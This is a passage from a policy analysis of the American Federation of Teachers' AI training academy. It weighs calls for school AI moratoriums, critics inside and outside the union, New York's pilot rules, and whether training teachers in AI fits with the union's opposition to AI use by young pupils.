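Fairplay wants schools to stop using generative AI for five years, until researchers can establish whether it is safe for young people and helps them learn. An open letter from the group had more than 200 signatories, including medical professionals, according to Class Size Matters' *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter* (2026). New York City Council members used the *Sign On Letter* to ask the mayor for a separate pause.

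Fairplay's best argument is that sellers should have to show that their software works before children use it, because children have to attend school and can't easily refuse what their teacher assigns. Josh Golin told Common Dreams that the academy's deal with Microsoft "elides the most important question of all", whether pupils should use these products in school. Better privacy terms in a contract don't help a pupil who has stopped practising writing.

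Golin went too far in saying there was "no evidence" that AI products teach children effectively, since the Google-backed trial in Sierra Leone found a sizeable gain in mathematics. Five years is also a long time for products that change every few months, and a pause without exceptions would prevent the classroom trials needed to justify ending it. New York avoids this by keeping small pilots, but its one-year limit leaves little time to measure their effects before the April report.

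Others have proposed periods in between. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

#### The union should not promote these products

The academy's most direct critics think the union shouldn't be teaching AI use at all. Cherkin and Champney argue that nobody can use AI ethically, because companies built the models on plagiarised work. They also believe the companies want to replace teachers, which would make the partnership a strategic mistake for a union. Nancy Bailey, a former teacher who writes about education, also opposes the union's promotion of AI products.

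Cherkin and Champney's warning about jobs is plausible as a long-term risk. Their main example is Alpha School, a private school model that uses AI tutoring instead of human teachers for academic subjects. Alpha isn't one of the academy's funders, and its existence doesn't prove that the funders have similar plans. But a district short of money could use a company's product to replace teachers even if the company didn't intend that.

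The World Socialist Web Site objects that the Standard makes the union police its own members, because the Standard's clearest bans are instructions for teachers. The objection is largely right about those bans, though Microsoft has accepted many other duties.

These critics also have a practical alternative, which is for a union to bargain over AI, as the St. Paul local did, without running courses on it. The AFT would lose some knowledge and access to the companies, but it would no longer endorse the idea that good teachers use AI. This approach would do less for members whose districts already expect them to use AI.

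Conservatives are also divided over AI. Walberg and the Trump administration want more of it in education, while Bannon appeared with Weingarten at an event critical of the industry.

### Dissent inside the unions

The organised opposition within the UFT comes from a caucus, the Movement of Rank and File Educators (MORE). Before the city announced its policy, MORE was campaigning with parents for the two-year moratorium. The caucus reported more than 4,000 signatures on the petition, two meetings with the chancellor and his staff, and a letter to the mayor signed by more than half of the City Council.

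MORE disagrees with the union's leaders about how to treat the spread of AI. Weingarten considers the technology "here to stay", while MORE objects to "the narrative of inevitability" and wants to change that narrative from the ground up. The caucus says that some city school officials hold a Google-linked fellowship whose stated goals include finding ways to "convert skeptics". It fears that teachers will hear about AI from enthusiastic colleagues instead of salespeople. The academy plans to have coaches pass on their training, which could work similarly, although its courses also cover the risks.

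The caucus overstates its case when it claims that no peer-reviewed study proves AI works. Its stronger complaint is that schools in New York are pushing teachers to adopt AI tools that give pupils instant feedback on their writing. Training helps a teacher judge such a tool, but doesn't give the teacher a right to refuse it.

Other members support the leadership but share some of the critics' worries. Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history in New York, tells her students that they will never develop critical thinking if they rely on AI to do it for them. She told Sparks that the students worry about AI's effects on themselves and the environment, "but they still use it". She therefore agrees with Weingarten about working with the companies and teaching students to use their products.

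Elected representatives approved the general direction when the 2024 convention passed a resolution and the executive council endorsed the academy, but neither decision was a vote of the full membership. The World Socialist Web Site says that no educators in the union voted on the Microsoft agreement or were consulted about it. Unions commonly let members vote on a finished labour contract that covers them, but the Standard isn't a labour contract.

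### Whether the AFT's two positions fit together

The AFT can train teachers in AI and oppose its use by young children without contradicting itself. A first-grade teacher, for example, can use a chatbot to make vocabulary cards without her pupils ever using it. In *The Race Around AI*, Weingarten presents the academy as a way to get the benefits of the technology while reducing its harms.

Planning was also part of the academy's purpose from the start. On WNYC's *NYC Teachers' Union Embraces AI*, the reporter Jessica Gould expected the training to cover the "backend" of teaching, meaning planning and materials.

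#### What the training is for where pupils can't use AI

Even under the Los Angeles rules, teachers could use the training to prepare lessons faster, as the teachers in the English trial did, and to advise their district on which products to allow later. They could also use it to redesign homework, because a ban on district devices doesn't stop pupils from using a chatbot on their phones.

New York adds a fourth use, because its pilots require "the direct supervision of a trained educator". At 30 pupils to a class, 50,000 pupils would make about 1,700 classes, so the pilots need at most 1,700 teachers. One of the five pilots uses Playlab, where Xiao and colleagues found that educators rarely tested their chatbots for misuse, so a short course on such testing would be valuable there. The city hasn't specified what training counts, or whether the academy's courses would.

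Teachers' use of AI is hard to separate from pupils' use, however. When a teacher hands out a worksheet written by AI, the pupils are learning from AI without using it themselves. Pupils in the Turkish trial lost motivation when their teachers had an AI assistant. A ban on student-facing tools does not prevent this, so the AFT's training needs to teach careful editing for its two positions to work together.

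#### Does training increase pupils' use?

Training probably makes teachers use AI more. Many courses aim to do that, and some teachers left the San Antonio workshop with new habits. Nobody has measured whether the academy's training also leads pupils to use AI more.

Whether the academy's training leads to more chatbot use by pupils probably depends on the district. Teachers in New York's lower grades can't give pupils a chatbot, however confident the training makes them, but teachers in districts without limits can. The AFT has called for a ban in elementary schools, but those districts don't have to follow it. The union's training could therefore increase the use it opposes in districts that ignored its advice.

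The union could reduce that risk by teaching its own age limits in every academy course. The Standard requires the academy to warn teachers against certain uses of AI, but giving AI tools to elementary pupils isn't one of them. If the union controls the courses, as it says it does, it can add that warning without Microsoft's or Anthropic's agreement.
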